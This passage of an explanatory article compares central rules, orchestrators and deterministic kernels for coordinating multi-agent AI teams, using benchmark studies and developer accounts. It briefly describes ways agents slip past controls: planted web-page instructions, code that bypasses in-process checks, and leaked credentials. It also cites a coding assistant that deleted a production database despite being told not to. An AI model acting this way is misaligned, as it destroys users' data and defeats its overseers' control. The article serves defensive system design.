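# Central rules and free coordination in multi-agent AI systems

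## What can be fixed centrally and what can be left to the agents

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that work on a shared job and exchange messages or files. Each agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a database query, and reads the result, until it finishes or something stops it. The agents need a way to divide the work and settle disagreements. A designer can leave this to them, or can write a program that fixes who does what, which checks must run and which agent's answer is final. The designer can also fix some of these decisions in the program and leave the rest to the agents.

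*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, keeps track of its task, decides, acts and adjusts to the outcome. This loop separates an agent from a fixed script, which doesn't change course when its observations change. The paper describes the model as only one part of the agent. The other part is the "harness", the ordinary software that feeds the model information, runs its tools and stores its state. Nearly every rule that a designer can impose on an agent from outside sits in that software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, describes a consequence of the loop. The model chooses the actions, their order and their number while it runs, so the same agent may take a different path the next time it does the same task.

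*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems where one agent directs all the others, systems with several tiers of directing agents, systems where agents negotiate directly with each other, and systems where all agents read from and write to a shared pool of messages. For a designer, the main distinction is between central coordination, where one component plans, assigns, reviews or combines the work, and free coordination, where the agents sort this out among themselves with no component in charge.

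In a centrally controlled system, the kind of component in charge matters more than the layout. It may be an orchestrator, which is a language-model agent whose decisions vary from run to run. It may instead be a kernel, which is a deterministic program that always gives the same answer to the same input. Every agent action must pass through the kernel before taking effect.

A hypothetical team of four agents prepares background reports on companies. A collector searches the web and company filings, an analyst extracts and assesses figures, a writer drafts the report, and a sender delivers it to the client. The sender can also file the report in an outside register that other firms consult. Entries are hard to withdraw, so filing is the step where a mistake is hardest to contain.

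### Five decisions, five places to put them

In a multi-agent system, someone or something has to decide who does what, in which order, what counts as checked, who wins a disagreement, and when to stop. If the designer leaves these five decisions open, the agents still make them, but in a way nobody chose. Each decision can be made at any of five levels, as the invented team shows.

| Decision | Agents' own choice | Instruction in the prompt | Orchestrator | Check in the application | Kernel |
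|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Agents claim tasks as they like | "Only the sender files reports" | Assigns filing to the sender | The developer gives the filing tool to the sender alone | Rejects filing requests from any other agent |
| In which order | The writer starts when it sees fit | "Wait for the analyst" | Calls the writer after the analyst | Code starts the writer when the analyst returns | Rejects a draft until the log holds the analyst's result |
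| What counts as checked | The analyst's word is enough | "Confirm every figure at its source" | Asks the analyst to confirm and reads the reply | A function looks for source links in the final text | Rejects a filing whose figures lack a matching source record |
| Who wins a disagreement | Agents argue until one gives way | "The annual report beats the press" | Picks one of the figures | A function picks the annual report's figure | Rejects figures that contradict the annual report on record |
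| When to stop | Agents stop when the report looks finished | "Use at most 60 searches" | Declares the job finished | A counter in the collector's loop | Refuses every search after the 60th |

The options in each row differ in who can get around the rule. When the agents choose for themselves, they have no rule to break, only habits that may change with the wording of a message.

An instruction in the prompt cannot force an agent to comply. Kaptein and colleagues grant that an agent told never to email customer data will do so less often, but nothing prevents the email if the agent goes ahead anyway. The agent may misread the instruction, or follow a contrary one that somebody planted in a web page it reads. It may also forget. In its guidance for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic warns that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as its context window, the text it can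 take in at once, fills up. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Software can at least ensure that the model receives the instruction. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a design in which a small program fetches the rules that apply and puts them at the head of the prompt before every call to the model. That should help with forgetting, but the model can still break the rules.

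With an orchestrator, either the orchestrator or the agents below it can fail to follow the rule. The orchestrator is a language model working from a prompt, so it has all the weaknesses just described. The agents receive its orders as text, which they too can misread, and a collector with its own tools can keep searching after the orchestrator has told it to stop. The advantage is that an orchestrator can use judgement. For example, it can notice that a source looks dubious, which is hard to write down as a rule.

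A check that the developer adds to the application can be ordinary code, so no agent can argue its way past it. Anthropic's "hooks", for example, are commands that Claude Code runs at set points in its work, so that certain actions always happen whether or not the model would have chosen them. But such checks may not cover every step. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review*, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool checks only on the tools to which the developer attached them. In the invented team, a wrong figure could therefore pass from analyst to writer without an input or output check. Kaptein and colleagues also point out that an agent able to write and run code can, in principle, write code that bypasses checks running inside its own process.

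A kernel closes those gaps because every action has to pass through it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a sequence in which the model proposes an action in a fixed format, a program that contains no language model allows or denies it, and a trusted component carries it out only if it is allowed. If the program is correct and nothing can bypass it, no text the model produces can cause a forbidden action. The kernel needs a step between proposing an action and carrying it out, so it can't be added to a system that passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes this distinction, treating the model's output, the agent's decision and the resulting action as separate events, each with its own controls.

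Agents can't ignore a kernel-level check, but people can weaken it by loosening the rules or bypass it by connecting a tool outside the kernel. An agent can also do damage with actions the rules permit, because the check guarantees only that actions are authorised, not that the model behaves well. Some designs also use a model's judgement. *AgentKernel* (2026) runs fast deterministic rules first, with a language model as an optional validator for ambiguous or high-impact cases. Only the deterministic rules count as a kernel-level check, and the validator is as fallible as any other model.

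*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the last two columns as "developer-dependent" and "architecturally enforced", respectively. That distinction seems slightly too neat, since a developer writes the kernel too. The advantage of the kernel is that developers have one place to get right instead of a dozen.

Human approval has no column of its own because a person can be involved at any level. An agent can ignore "Ask a colleague before filing" when it is only an instruction in the prompt, but not when a kernel blocks the filing until the colleague approves.

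### Kernels that schedule and kernels that govern

Products and papers use the word "kernel" for programs with different jobs. Xu and colleagues, who propose a design called ArbiterOS, distinguish between the kernel as scheduler and the kernel as governor. A scheduler divides scarce resources among agents and treats each agent as a black box. A governor inspects the steps of an agent's work and decides whether the agent may take the next one.

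The standard example of a scheduler is *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which lets many agents share a language model. It places their requests in queues and serves them either in order of arrival or in turn, a slice of time each. In a test with up to 250 agents at once and a model that could handle one request at a time, the whole batch took 152 minutes without AIOS, 74 with first-come-first-served and 77 with turn-taking. Scheduling saved a lot of time, but it doesn't determine whether a request should go ahead. In the invented team, a pure scheduler would keep the collector's searches from crowding out the analyst, but it would also pass on a false filing.

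In practice, the distinction between scheduling and governing is not sharp. AIOS also governs agents through an access manager, which checks an agent's permissions before the agent reads another agent's data and asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletions. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a single kernel that both schedules and gates actions. The kernel checks whether the tool is on the allowed list, whether the action's impact stays under a ceiling and whether a clearance service approves. The related term "agent operating system" is no more precise, since *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) reports that the label is used for runtime kernels, orchestration, data platforms and governance. In *LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (2023), the kernel is the language model itself, which is the component a governing kernel is meant to restrain. The actions a program can refuse are therefore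 a better basis for judging a product than its name.

The term "arbiter" can be similarly misleading. The "Arbiter Loop" in ArbiterOS is a function of a deterministic kernel. It interrupts the agent after every instruction and checks the state of the work against the rules before letting the next instruction run. It can take a language model's confidence score as an input and send every case with a low score to a human reviewer. The score may vary between runs, but the kernel always responds to a given score in the same way. In *From Craft to Kernel* (2026), Wen, Chen and colleagues describe Arbiter-K, a later prototype that also wraps the language model in a deterministic kernel. An arbiter agent, by contrast, is a language model with authority to decide between other agents' conflicting claims or actions, and it belongs with the orchestrator in the table above.

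### Three things that "predictable" can mean

The usual argument for central rules is that they make a system predictable, which can mean at least three things. The system may follow the same steps every time (path consistency). It may reach the same result every time (low run-to-run variance). Or it may have a bounded worst case, meaning that the harm it can do stays below some limit whatever path it takes.

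The literature doesn't draw these distinctions consistently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats steps and results as one question about consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measure them separately, treat severity of harm as a matter of safety, and use "predictability" for a fourth property, whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. They also show that variation is hard to eliminate. They ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words, but results still differed between runs.

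An invented example shows how the three properties differ. The team must report the revenue of Tarnbrook, a pump maker. The annual report gives the correct figure, 40 million, and a trade magazine gives 44 million.

Suppose first that the designer imposes a fixed workflow, in which code always runs the collector, analyst, writer and sender in that order. The steps are the same in all ten runs, but the analyst relies on the annual report in six and the magazine in four, so the register ends up with four false entries.

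Over ten runs in which the agents coordinate freely, their steps vary but the result is stable. In some runs the analyst does its own search, and in others the writer questions the figure, but the figure is 40 million in all ten reports. However, nothing limits the damage an agent can do, and in an eleventh run the sender might file the client's confidential notes along with the report.

Finally, the team can stay free while a kernel enforces a single rule, that no filing goes out without a person's approval. Paths and figures still vary between runs, and two runs produce no report, but nothing enters the register without a person's approval. This guarantee covers only the register, and it is only as reliable as the reviewer, who under time pressure may become what Kaptein and colleagues call a rubber stamp.

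A team that always takes the same steps to the same answer can still be wrong, and may file the incorrect figure of 44 million ten times out of ten. A good average is also a poor guide to the worst case, because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes, most agent failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

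### One report, traced twice

Under free coordination, the Tarnbrook job might go like this. The collector announces that it will look for filings. The analyst, with nothing to do yet, runs its own search, finds the trade magazine and posts its figure of 44 million to the shared folder. It also finds a lawsuit that the collector's search would have missed. The writer starts drafting. When the collector returns with the annual report, which gives 40 million, the writer asks the analyst about the difference. The analyst replies that the magazine is more recent, and the collector doesn't argue. The writer labels its text "final draft", and the sender takes "final" to mean that the text is ready and files it.

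The agents made all five decisions without breaking a rule: the analyst took on searching because it was idle, drafting began before collection had ended, a confident reply was accepted as a check, the agent that argued last settled the disagreement, and the job ended because of one word in a file name. In another run, the sender might ask whether the draft is ready, and the error might then come to light. The run also turned up the lawsuit, because the analyst worked outside its role. This is a small example of an emergent strategy, meaning a way of working that no designer specified.

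Suppose the same four agents run under a governing kernel with the rules from the last column of the table. They still choose what to search for, how to read it and how to phrase it. The analyst may still stray from its task and find the lawsuit, since searching is open to every agent until the sixtieth query. The analyst posts the revenue figure of 44 million as before, and the writer uses it. The sender then proposes to file. The kernel confirms that the request comes from the sender, looks up each figure in the draft, and finds that the revenue contradicts the annual report on record. It denies the request and returns the reason. The writer changes the figure to 40 million, the sender proposes again, and the filing goes out.

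The kernel chose the figure by applying a ranking of sources that somebody had written beforehand, without working out which figure was true. If Tarnbrook had corrected its accounts after the annual report came out, the same rule would have forced the outdated number into the register. The kernel also would not have detected the error if the collector had fetched the annual report of a different company called Tarnbrook. The figure in the draft would have matched the record, and the filing would have gone through.

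## Choosing central or free coordination for a given task

Coordinating agents costs money, whether they follow central rules or organize themselves. Agents that divide a job must write and read messages, and they sometimes repeat each other's work. All of this uses tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge for them. A team is worth building only when the benefit of dividing the work exceeds the cost of coordination. Four questions about the task help a designer judge whether it does.

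- Does the job split into parts that agents can do without waiting for each other? If so, several agents can work at once, each with a context window to itself.
- Does each step depend on the one before? If so, agents have to pass on everything the next step needs, and the next agent never sees what they leave out.
- How many tools does the job need? One agent with many tools may pick the wrong one, but dividing the tools among several agents means more messages.
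- How well does one agent do alone? A team can add little to an agent that already succeeds most of the time.

A job can score high on both of the first two questions. For example, ten company profiles are independent, but the steps within each profile must be done in order.

### Five arrangements on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive experiment on these questions. The revised version of April 2026 covers 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The experiment uses three model families (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), six benchmarks and five arrangements, which the paper calls architectures.

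In the simplest arrangement, one agent does everything. Independent agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. Decentralised agents debate for three rounds to reach a consensus. Under central coordination, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents over up to five rounds and combines their results. Hybrid teams also have an orchestrator, but their agents can message each other directly.

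The orchestrator is a language model, so the experiment doesn't measure how useful a kernel would be. The decentralised agents aren't entirely free either, since code fixes the number of rounds and requires them to debate.

The table gives the share of tasks that one agent completed, averaged over the models, and the relative change with three kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Central |
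|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web navigation to find scattered facts | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −6.5% | −19.2% |
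| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft, step by step | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so the 9.2% gain on BrowseComp-Plus is a rise from 31.8% to 34.7%, or about three more tasks in a hundred. The decentralised figure for Terminal-Bench is an average of the paper's per-model results. On PlanCraft, which tests sequential planning, losses ranged from 39.1% for hybrid teams to 70%.

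Finance Agent and PlanCraft illustrate the first two questions. A financial question often splits into parts. In one run under central coordination, three agents separately researched regulation and news, company filings, and the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to go through the same material in sequence and didn't examine any of it in enough depth. In PlanCraft, one agent could craft a stone wall in three actions: looking up the recipe, placing the material, and crafting. The central team assigned the recipe, the inventory, and the crafting to separate agents, but only the crafting agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

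These results support dividing some jobs among agents more than they support putting an orchestrator in charge. On financial analysis, central teams completed 63.1% of tasks and decentralised teams 60.9%, a difference of about one of the benchmark's 50 questions. Even agents that never exchanged a message did 57% better than a single agent. Average scores over all six benchmarks were close, at 46.6% for one agent, 47.7% for decentralised teams and 46.3% for central teams. The kind of task mattered far more than the choice between central and decentralised coordination.

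Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools and matched them on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial, so that a team couldn't win simply by using more. Some of their own figures suggest that the match was loose, though. The single agent was limited to ten steps, while the central team's three agents could take up to 45 in total. Success per thousand tokens was also three times higher for the single agent than for the central team (67.7 against 21.5), although their success rates were nearly the same, which is hard to reconcile with equal token use. If the teams did have more tokens to use, that could explain some of their gains, and it makes their losses more convincing.

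### What the error figures measure

The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by a factor of 4.4. A single agent fails on 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have an error rate only 1.9 times as high. The factor of 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers as one agent.

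Kim and colleagues use two measures. Task-level error amplification is the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, where the error rate is the share of tasks that end in failure:

A(task) = E(team) / E(one agent), with E = 1 − success rate

A value above 1 means the team fails more often. The paper puts this measure at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates give 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for central coordination, so on average the orchestrator barely changed the number of wrong answers.

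The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are values of trace-level error amplification, which is meant to measure the extra work that arises when coordination between agents fails. Kim and colleagues estimate it from the tokens in the record of each run. A single agent scores 1.0, hybrid teams 5.1 and decentralised teams 7.8. The measure is hard to interpret because its highest value, 17.2, belongs to agents that exchange no messages, and the paper counts no coordination failures for them. It is also a poor guide to success, as it has no significant effect in the paper's statistical model, which accounts for the other coordination measures (p = 0.66).

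The paper's count of errors by type is more useful to a designer. Agents lost track of facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases under a central orchestrator, 11.2% when decentralised and 15.8–25.2% when one agent worked alone. Contradiction rates followed the same order. Numerical errors were equally common with an orchestrator and with a debate. Hybrid teams took the most turns and failed at coordination most often, in 12.4% of cases compared with 1.8% for central teams.

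### Tool counts and the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams do worse as the number of tools grows, because coordination leaves each agent too few tokens to handle them. Their benchmark results don't clearly support this. Decentralised teams gained on Workbench, which has the most tools (sixteen), while central teams lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. The number of tools varies only between benchmarks, so the analysis effectively has six data points, not 260. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, the p-value of the tool effect rises from 0.002 to 0.205, and they call the effect a directional pattern.

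*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studies one agent that chooses from a library of skills, which are packaged abilities that replace separate agents. The agent performed nearly as well as a multi-agent system and used far fewer tokens. Its choices got worse once the library passed a certain size, but mainly because some skills were similar, and sorting the skills into a hierarchy helped. The number of tools alone may therefore be the wrong measure for deciding when to add a second agent. A designer whose agent keeps picking the wrong tool could first try merging or regrouping the tools.

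The answer to the fourth question has become a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression, an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from properties of the model, the task and the team. In standardised units, adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040) and a negative effect that grows with the single agent's success rate (−0.236). The two cancel at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average success rate, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45%. Since single agents averaged 46.6%, the cancellation point ought to be somewhat above 46.6%, so "around half" seems safer than 45%.

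Some direct evidence supports the rule. On SWE-bench Verified, the weak model GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% under an orchestrator, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. With only 20 tasks per model, each of these figures is uncertain by about 20 points, but the rule predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 such cases. The rule can't explain the results on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, however. A single agent had almost the same success rate on both, about 35%, but central coordination raised the rate on Finance Agent by 80.8% and lowered it on Terminal-Bench by 19.2%.

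The statistics are also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's success rate remains significant after their corrections. But that term only shows that configurations do better on tasks that one agent already does well. The claim that teams stop helping depends on the interaction between that success rate and the number of agents, and that interaction is no longer significant (p = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

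Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, also point out that a team's gain can seem related to the single agent's score even when capability has no effect on the gain. The gain is the team's score minus the single agent's score, so a lucky run by the single agent raises its score and lowers the gain.

They then tested the rule on customer service, where a simulated customer supplies information bit by bit. They compared one agent with a central team made from the same model, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent operated the database and a third advised on company policy. In about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team never outperformed the single agent with the main simulated customer, and on average it scored 28 points lower. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points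 lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent while spending 5.5 times as much.

Part of that loss comes from how Yang and Shi built the team. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools while planning, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose this and had prepared a fix, but they did not rerun the full experiment. Their result is therefore better evidence about one badly informed orchestrator than about orchestrators in general. Still, it shows how much a team can lose when the planning agent doesn't know what the other agent can do.

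### How well the model predicts the best arrangement

Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google blog post about an earlier version of the paper with 180 configurations, that their predictive model finds the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". In the revised paper, the 87% refers more narrowly to configurations that were held out when the predictive model was fitted, and these came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. Choosing at random among five arrangements would be right 20% of the time, and choosing only by the language model's capability would be right 54% of the time.

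The same equation has a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fit. The two results are compatible because choosing an arrangement only requires ranking the options correctly. If the equation predicts a success rate of 60% for a central team and 50% for one agent, and the true rates are 40% and 30%, both predictions are 20 points too high, but the central team is still the right choice.

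Most of the equation's 20 parameters add little. A version with just the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. The full version also failed when Kim and colleagues tested it on web navigation with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted each time that the hybrid team would do best, at 56%, but the hybrid teams reached 39% to 44%, and a central or decentralised team did best with every model. The results are a reasonable starting point for a task that resembles one of the six benchmarks. For any other task, or with a much newer model, a small trial is likely to be more useful than the equation.

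### Free agents with a shared store

Debate is only one way for agents to coordinate without central control, and perhaps not a good one, since every agent has to read what all the others write. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the trouble with larger teams to this reading burden. In the paper's system, ScaleMAS, all agents get the same prompt, and none has a role or gives orders. An agent can publish finished work to a shared store, search the store, or open a particular message. Searches rank messages higher if other agents have built on them and return only a limited number, so an agent's reading doesn't grow with the team.

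With a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, success on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 38.1% with one agent to 65.3% with sixteen. Qi and colleagues also built a test in which agents look for contradictions planted in a large body of software documentation, and the score on that test rose from 4.1% to 29.4%. With the same amount of compute, ScaleMAS did better than both debating agents and a system with a central coordinator. When one agent failed midway, the rest did about as well as a team that had started with one fewer agent.

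The comparison comes from the designers of ScaleMAS, who had an incentive to tune their own system well. They also tested the coordinator at only one team size, because it decides for itself how many agents to launch. Both tasks reward wide searching, and nothing here suggests that the store would help a team on PlanCraft. Budgets probably also explain much of the difference from the Google experiment. Eight ScaleMAS agents used about 20 million tokens per question on BrowseComp-Plus, against an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for Kim and colleagues. The two counts cover different things, but that could not explain such a large gap. Kim and colleagues' warning that each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four applies to small, fixed budgets.

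ScaleMAS has some central rules. Its store, an ordinary program, rejects any message that refers to something nonexistent or fails to state what each reference contributed. No agent can skip this check, so the store acts as a kernel for messages, but the agents remain free to divide the work among themselves. A designer can therefore centralise the rules for sharing work and still let agents decide who does what.

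### What developers tried on large projects

The experiments use tasks that take minutes or hours. Developers describe much larger jobs in three accounts, which differ on whether agents need someone in charge.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026 by Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, describes running hundreds of agents on one project. Cursor began with agents of equal status because it expected a plan made in advance to be too rigid. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and claimed a task. Locks on that file slowed twenty agents to the pace of two or three, so Cursor replaced them with a check that rejected outdated changes. This did not solve the more basic problem that no agent was responsible for the whole project. As a result, the agents made small, safe changes, avoided the difficult parts, and kept working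 without making progress.

Cursor then divided the roles. Planners explore the code, create tasks, and can appoint more planners for particular areas. Workers carry out one task each without talking to other workers, and at the end of each cycle a judge agent decides whether to continue. With this arrangement, agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. In another run, agents spent over three weeks converting Cursor's own code from one software framework to another, though Lin says the result still needed careful review. Cursor also tried adding an integrator agent to control quality and resolve conflicts. It removed the integrator because it held up the workers, who could already resolve conflicts themselves. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure lies somewhere between the extremes.

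*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which sixteen agents, with no orchestrator, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent usually chose the "next most obvious" problem and claimed it by writing a small file. After two weeks and just under $20,000, the compiler had 100,000 lines and could build a working version of Linux, but the programs it produced were slower than those from the established compiler GCC with all optimisations switched off.

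Automatic tests did much of what a planner would otherwise have done. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system, not a kernel that governs agents). Compiling it is one large task, so all sixteen agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files and the new compiler only a random selection, so that different agents found different faults. In terms of the four questions, he made the job divisible rather than appointing a manager.

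He also added central rules where free coordination failed. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up automatic checks on every change. He gave some agents special duties, such as removing duplicate code or looking after the documentation. New features still broke existing ones as the compiler approached the limit of what the model could do.

Equal agents may need good tests to work without a planner, since a failing test gives an agent its next task and a way to check whether it has succeeded. The two projects can't confirm this, because they differed in their models, prompts and number of agents as well as their tests. Any of these differences could explain why Cursor's agents avoided hard problems and Carlini's did not.

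The third account, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), describes a product that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the research and divides the question among subagents that search at the same time. Early versions launched 50 subagents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one subagent to study the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

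The developers kept the lead agent but changed what it had to tell the subagents. Each subagent received an objective, an output format, advice on sources and tools, and clear limits to its task. The prompt also included rules on effort, such as one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research. For some kinds of output, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work to a file and send the lead agent only a reference, because details get lost when everything passes through one agent. The lead agent still waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole job. It also could not redirect a subagent while the subagent was working.

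None of the three accounts has a control group that would isolate the effect of central or free coordination. Cursor tried one arrangement after another while rewriting its prompts, which Lin considers more important than the models or the surrounding software. Carlini did not run a second team under an orchestrator. Anthropic compared its system with a single agent and reports that the team did 90.2% better, but this was an internal test without equal budgets. The company also found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance on a web-search benchmark, and its multi-agent systems used about four times as many tokens as its single agents. The extra tokens may therefore account for much of the gain. Both companies also sell such agents and presumably would have been slower to publish a failure.

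The accounts record how coordination breaks down over days or weeks, which short benchmark tasks can't show. For example, a test that gives each agent one question and a few minutes would hardly reveal a team's tendency to avoid hard problems. The accounts also show how quickly advice goes out of date. In June 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems because too little of it can happen in parallel, but within eight months both companies were describing large coding projects by teams of agents.

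### The questions applied to the company reports

For the four-agent team that prepares background reports, the answers differ by stage. Collection splits well because company filings, court records, press coverage and ownership data sit in separate places, and an agent can search one without waiting for another. Each later step depends on the one before it, since the analyst needs the documents, the writer needs the analysis, and the sender needs a finished report. The job takes about six tools, which are easy to tell apart, so the tools are no reason to add agents.

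The fourth question requires a trial. Suppose the designer picks 40 companies for which the firm already has reliable reports, and has one agent with all the tools prepare each report from scratch. Reviewers accept 14 of the 40, or 35%. With so few reports, the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, so it is probably, but not certainly, below the threshold. The reasons for rejection are more useful than the percentage. Suppose that in most of the 26 failures the agent never found an important document, and that it rarely misread one it had. Extra searching is then more likely to help than a second opinion on the analysis.

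The designer puts an orchestrator in charge of collection. The collector, the analyst and the writer all search, because the analyst and the writer would otherwise be idle, and the orchestrator assigns each of them one kind of source with clear limits. Fixed assignments in code would be cheaper, but they couldn't change in response to what the searches find. If a search on Tarnbrook finds a lawsuit, the orchestrator has to decide which agent looks for the court documents and which checks whether the annual report mentions it.

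The case for an orchestrator over a debate is modest, because the two scored about two points apart on financial analysis, the benchmark in the Google experiment that most resembles company reports. The orchestrator's advantage is that it loses track of fewer established facts, which matters here because missing material spoiled most of the single agent's reports. A shared store in the style of ScaleMAS would be better for thirty agents searching at once, but with only three, no agent has too much to read.

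The PlanCraft results are a reason not to divide the later steps any further, and they make it unclear whether the analyst and the writer should be separate agents. The designer keeps them separate because a writer who questions a figure may catch a mistake, but the analyst has to hand over its full sources and calculations, not just a summary. Filing stays behind the kernel regardless, because the experiments measured how often agents complete a task, not how much harm a wrong entry in the register would do.

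The designer now gives the team the same 40 companies and reruns the single agent with as many tokens as the team used. If reviewers accept 17 of the team's reports and 15 of the single agent's, the difference could easily be chance, and the orchestrator isn't worth its cost. If they accept 26 and 15, it probably is. The designer will have to run the single agent again when a better model comes out.

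## Writing rules that a kernel can enforce

The company-report team files its reports through a kernel no matter how its agents divide the rest of the work, so the designer has to write the kernel's rules. A kernel can only test the information available to it when an agent proposes an action: which agent is asking, what the request contains, where the contents came from, and what the log records about earlier actions. It can't apply "File only correct reports," though that would be a sensible instruction to a colleague.

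### One filing, step by step

Suppose the sender wants to file the report on Tarnbrook. Its model produces a request to use a tool called `file_report`. Nothing reaches the register yet, because only the kernel has the register's password. *AgentKernel* relies on whoever deploys the system to close every other route to the register, and one password left in a configuration file could let an agent bypass the kernel and its rules.

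The kernel intercepts the request and checks its format. The request must contain the company's registration number, the text of the report and a source record for each figure, and nothing else. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, such a check won't stop an attacker who tricks the model into putting a harmful value in a valid field. Narrow tools make the check easier. If the sender could run any operating system command, the kernel would have to work out what each command does. Wen and colleagues built a program that does this, and it classified every such command in their collection of attacks, but there were only 36.

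The kernel then checks whether the sender may file reports. It identifies the sender by the connection the request came in on, since any agent can put another agent's name in a request. It also checks the budget, which allows one filing per job. The kernel has to deduct from the budget before the action runs, or two requests that arrive together could both pass.

Checking where data came from is harder. The usual method is taint tracking, in which the kernel labels material as untrusted or confidential and gives the same label to anything an agent makes from it. Arbiter-K, the prototype by Wen and colleagues, labels everything from outside sources or private files and everything the model writes. Labelled data can't reach a high-stakes action until a person or a deterministic check verifies it, which removes the label. Since a model writes every report in the invented team, every filing would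 need this verification.

Labels can also spread until they are useless. *AgentKernel* gives the example of a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and an excerpt from a web page. If everything from that session inherits the worst labels, even the harmless preference becomes untrusted and secret. The paper proposes labeling each item according to the passages that support it. This keeps more of the material usable, but the kernel has to identify those passages, and a cleverly written web page could cause it to pick the wrong ones.

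The designer could write three rules for filing in this form:

```
rule WHO_MAY_FILE, for file_report:
    if the request comes from the sender:     allow
    otherwise:                                refuse

rule ORIGIN_OF_FIGURES, for file_report:
    if any figure has no source record:       refuse
    if any figure comes from the open web
       and no person has approved it:         escalate
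    otherwise:                                allow

rule ONE_FILING_PER_JOB, for file_report:
    if the log shows a filing for this job:   refuse
    otherwise:                                allow
```

The kernel applies every rule that covers the action and refuses if any rule refuses. If none refuses, the request goes to a person when at least one rule escalates it or when no rule covers the action. Otherwise, the kernel allows it. This order of precedence comes from *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026), which calls the three outcomes allow, review and deny. Because one refusal outweighs any number of permissions, the order of the rules in the file doesn't matter, and adding a permissive rule later can't cancel a prohibition.

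The Tarnbrook report gives revenue of 40 million, which passes because it comes from the annual report. It also lists 300 employees, a number from the trade magazine's website, so the kernel escalates it to a person. After the person approves the number, the sender proposes the filing again. The approval has to cover the report's exact text, or the writer could change the report between approval and filing. The kernel can store a fingerprint of the approved text and compare it with what the sender submits.

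Finally, the kernel logs the request, the rules it applied, their version and the decision. VeriWeave Govern links the entries so that later changes show up:

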